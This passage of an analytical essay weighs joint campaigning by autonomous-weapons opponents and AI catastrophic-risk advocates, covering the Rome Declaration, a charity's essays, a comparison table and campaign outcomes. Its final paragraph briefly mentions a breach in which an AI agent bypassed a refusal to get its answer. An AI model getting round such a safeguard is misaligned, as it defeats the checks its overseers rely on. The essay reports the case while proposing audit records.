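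Campaigners against autonomous weapons seem to have gained nothing from the conference. It included presentations on AI in conventional forces, but the demands Clarke reports do not cover that subject. The omission may be sensible, since a short text has more force and nuclear command is an easier place to start. Still, it shows that two causes can join without either absorbing the other and yet leave out a third that was discussed at the same conference.

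The word "reckless" is a weakness because no government believes its own integration of AI into nuclear systems is reckless, so every nuclear power could sign a treaty with that wording and change nothing. A requirement that a named officer confirm every warning before it reaches the president would be harder to agree on but much harder to evade.

Two weeks later, more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders issued their own appeal, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that they might soon automate AI research and asked the American government to support an international effort to control its pace. Clarke calls the request vague. By her account, the appeal did not take up the nuclear demands from Rome, so bringing AI specialists to a disarmament conference had not put disarmament on their industry's agenda.

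### A charity borrows the language

Absorption could also begin inside a humanitarian organisation. Action on Armed Violence is a British charity that records the harm explosive weapons do to civilians. In October 2026 its director, Iain Overton, published an essay on AI weapons and the loss of human control. Its subtitle uses Yeats's image of a falcon that cannot hear its falconer to warn about weapons that people may soon be unable to understand or control. Catastrophic-risk advocates use very similar language about advanced AI.

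However, Overton applies it to military targeting, and he asks about protecting civilians and holding people accountable. His next articles kept to these concerns. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises Britain's Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare* (Overton, 2026), published on 22 November, the day after the Geneva conference ended, discusses governments' failure to agree on binding rules after 13 years of talks. The charity had broadened its framing to use a popular fear, but it made the same demands it would have made anyway. Gordon's essay on rogue agents and drones goes further, because it treats the two as one story.

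The borrowed language still risks suggesting that civilians die because machines are too complicated to understand. The pupils in Minab apparently died because of an old entry in a database, which anyone could have understood. If a charity blames such a strike on the machine's complexity, a defence ministry can show that the machine worked and present that as an answer. The charity's older demand, that armed forces record every civilian they kill, would apply to Minab whatever had gone wrong.

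### Which way the absorption runs

The table applies the four questions to each case. The last column lists what one partner or the other wanted but the text left out.

| | Whose demands survive? | Whose definitions? | Who organises and speaks? | What is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of 2015 | Campaigners', for offensive weapons | Campaigners' standard of control | AI researchers, hosted by the Future of Life Institute | Rules for defensive weapons; AGI |
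| Pledge of 2018 | Campaigners', for lethal weapons | The usual one for autonomous weapons, with "lethal" added | The institute and AI researchers, with some campaigners | Decision-support systems; AGI |
| Red Lines call | No specific demand from either side | Human control in a general sense | AI safety groups, with laureates and politicians | A ban on any particular weapon or AI system |
| Rome Declaration | Nuclear disarmers' and catastrophic-risk advocates' | Human control over nuclear launch | Nobel laureates and other experts | Autonomous weapons |
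| Overton's October essay | The charity's own | Lost control, applied to targeting | A humanitarian charity | Superintelligence |

Absorption has happened in both directions. Catastrophic-risk advocates who joined a campaign about weapons kept quiet about AGI, and the weapons campaigners' demand survived almost unchanged. In a campaign about AI in general, weapons became one example among many. The topic of the joint document seems to have mattered more than which partner was richer, since the Future of Life Institute was also the richer partner in 2015 and 2018, when the documents were about weapons.

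Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in other ways. A general call has to satisfy hundreds of signatories, so it would probably be vague even if humanitarian campaigners had written it. But campaigners can still use the pattern to test a text before they sign it, by asking whether a government could comply fully and still buy any autonomous weapon it liked. A government could do that under the Red Lines call, unless negotiators chose weapons as one of the lines, but not under a law based on the 2018 pledge.

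### What each side gains

Scientists' authority has produced at least one quick result. In 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology planned to open an AI weapons laboratory with an arms company. The AI researcher Toby Walsh organised a boycott with help from the Future of Life Institute, and more than 50 leading researchers from 30 countries joined. In less than a week, the university promised not to develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". A disarmament group could hardly have done this alone, because the university needed the researchers' willingness to work with it.

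AI companies depend on their staff in a similar way. The Red Lines organisers report that after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance in early 2026, more than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their own companies to keep the same limits. The letter did not stop the Pentagon from replacing Claude with other companies' models, so employees have limited influence when a government is the customer.

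Reach is the easiest gain from joint campaigning to measure, and perhaps the least valuable. The institute estimated in early 2019 that people had watched *Slaughterbots*, its short film about swarms of tiny killer drones, 70 million times. The coalition's TikTok videos reached 116,000 viewers in the year to May 2025. Yet the main opponents of a treaty barely changed their positions. Russia and the United States resisted negotiations in 2018, when the film was at its most popular, and weakened the text in Geneva in 2026. Fame and scientific prestige have changed how a university, and perhaps a parliament, behaved, but have had little visible effect on the largest armed forces.

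Joint campaigning also gives catastrophic-risk advocates access to contacts and negotiating experience, both of which they will need if they want a treaty on superintelligence. The weapons campaign has many members in Africa and Latin America, where AI safety groups have few contacts. It has also spent over a decade learning how diplomats remove words from a text in late-night negotiations.

### What it could cost them

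Governments may find a combined campaign easier to dismiss. In 2016 a British minister replied that fully autonomous systems did not exist yet. Drones that have reportedly killed people make that reply much harder to give. But if campaigners present those drones as a stage on the way to superintelligence, a minister can reply instead that superintelligence does not exist. This danger is plausible, but there is no known example of it. In the reported arguments in Geneva, Russia and the United States objected to new legal duties, and neither seems to have dismissed the concerns as science fiction.

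Joint campaigning could also drive away supporters. Jacobin introduced its interview with Sparrow by complaining that doomsday debates hide the killing already under way. Readers who share that irritation are natural supporters of a weapons treaty, but a campaign that warned of extinction would put some of them off. The experiments on public attention did not test whether people trust a campaign less because of its partners.

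Joint campaigning may harm catastrophic-risk advocates more than campaigners against autonomous weapons, though this harm gets less notice. If a single treaty covered both autonomous weapons and loss of control, a general who would accept a ban on self-replicating agents would oppose the whole text to protect his drone programme, and the less controversial rule would fail along with the other. In negotiations where any member can block a decision, opponents of either rule could block both.

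The Future of Life Institute has mostly avoided absorbing one cause into the other by running its campaigns separately. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* has 106,385 signatures, about three times as many as the 2015 letter on weapons. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Somebody who supports military autonomy can sign the statement because it does not depend on what governments do about drones, and a campaigner who finds superintelligence far-fetched can still sign the weapons letter.

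Separate campaigns can still share particular measures, ideally ones that each side would want even if the other did not exist. For example, both could call for armed forces to keep a protected record of what an AI system did before an attack, what it recommended and what the officer decided, and to let independent investigators read it. They could do so without agreeing on whether a drone and a superintelligence belong on the same continuum. After a strike like the one on Minab, the record could show a grieving family who had relied on the old entry and whether anyone had checked it. In a case like the Medicare breach, it could show that an agent had bypassed a refusal to get its answer. Armed forces would object that such records reveal secrets, and campaigners would have to settle who may read them.
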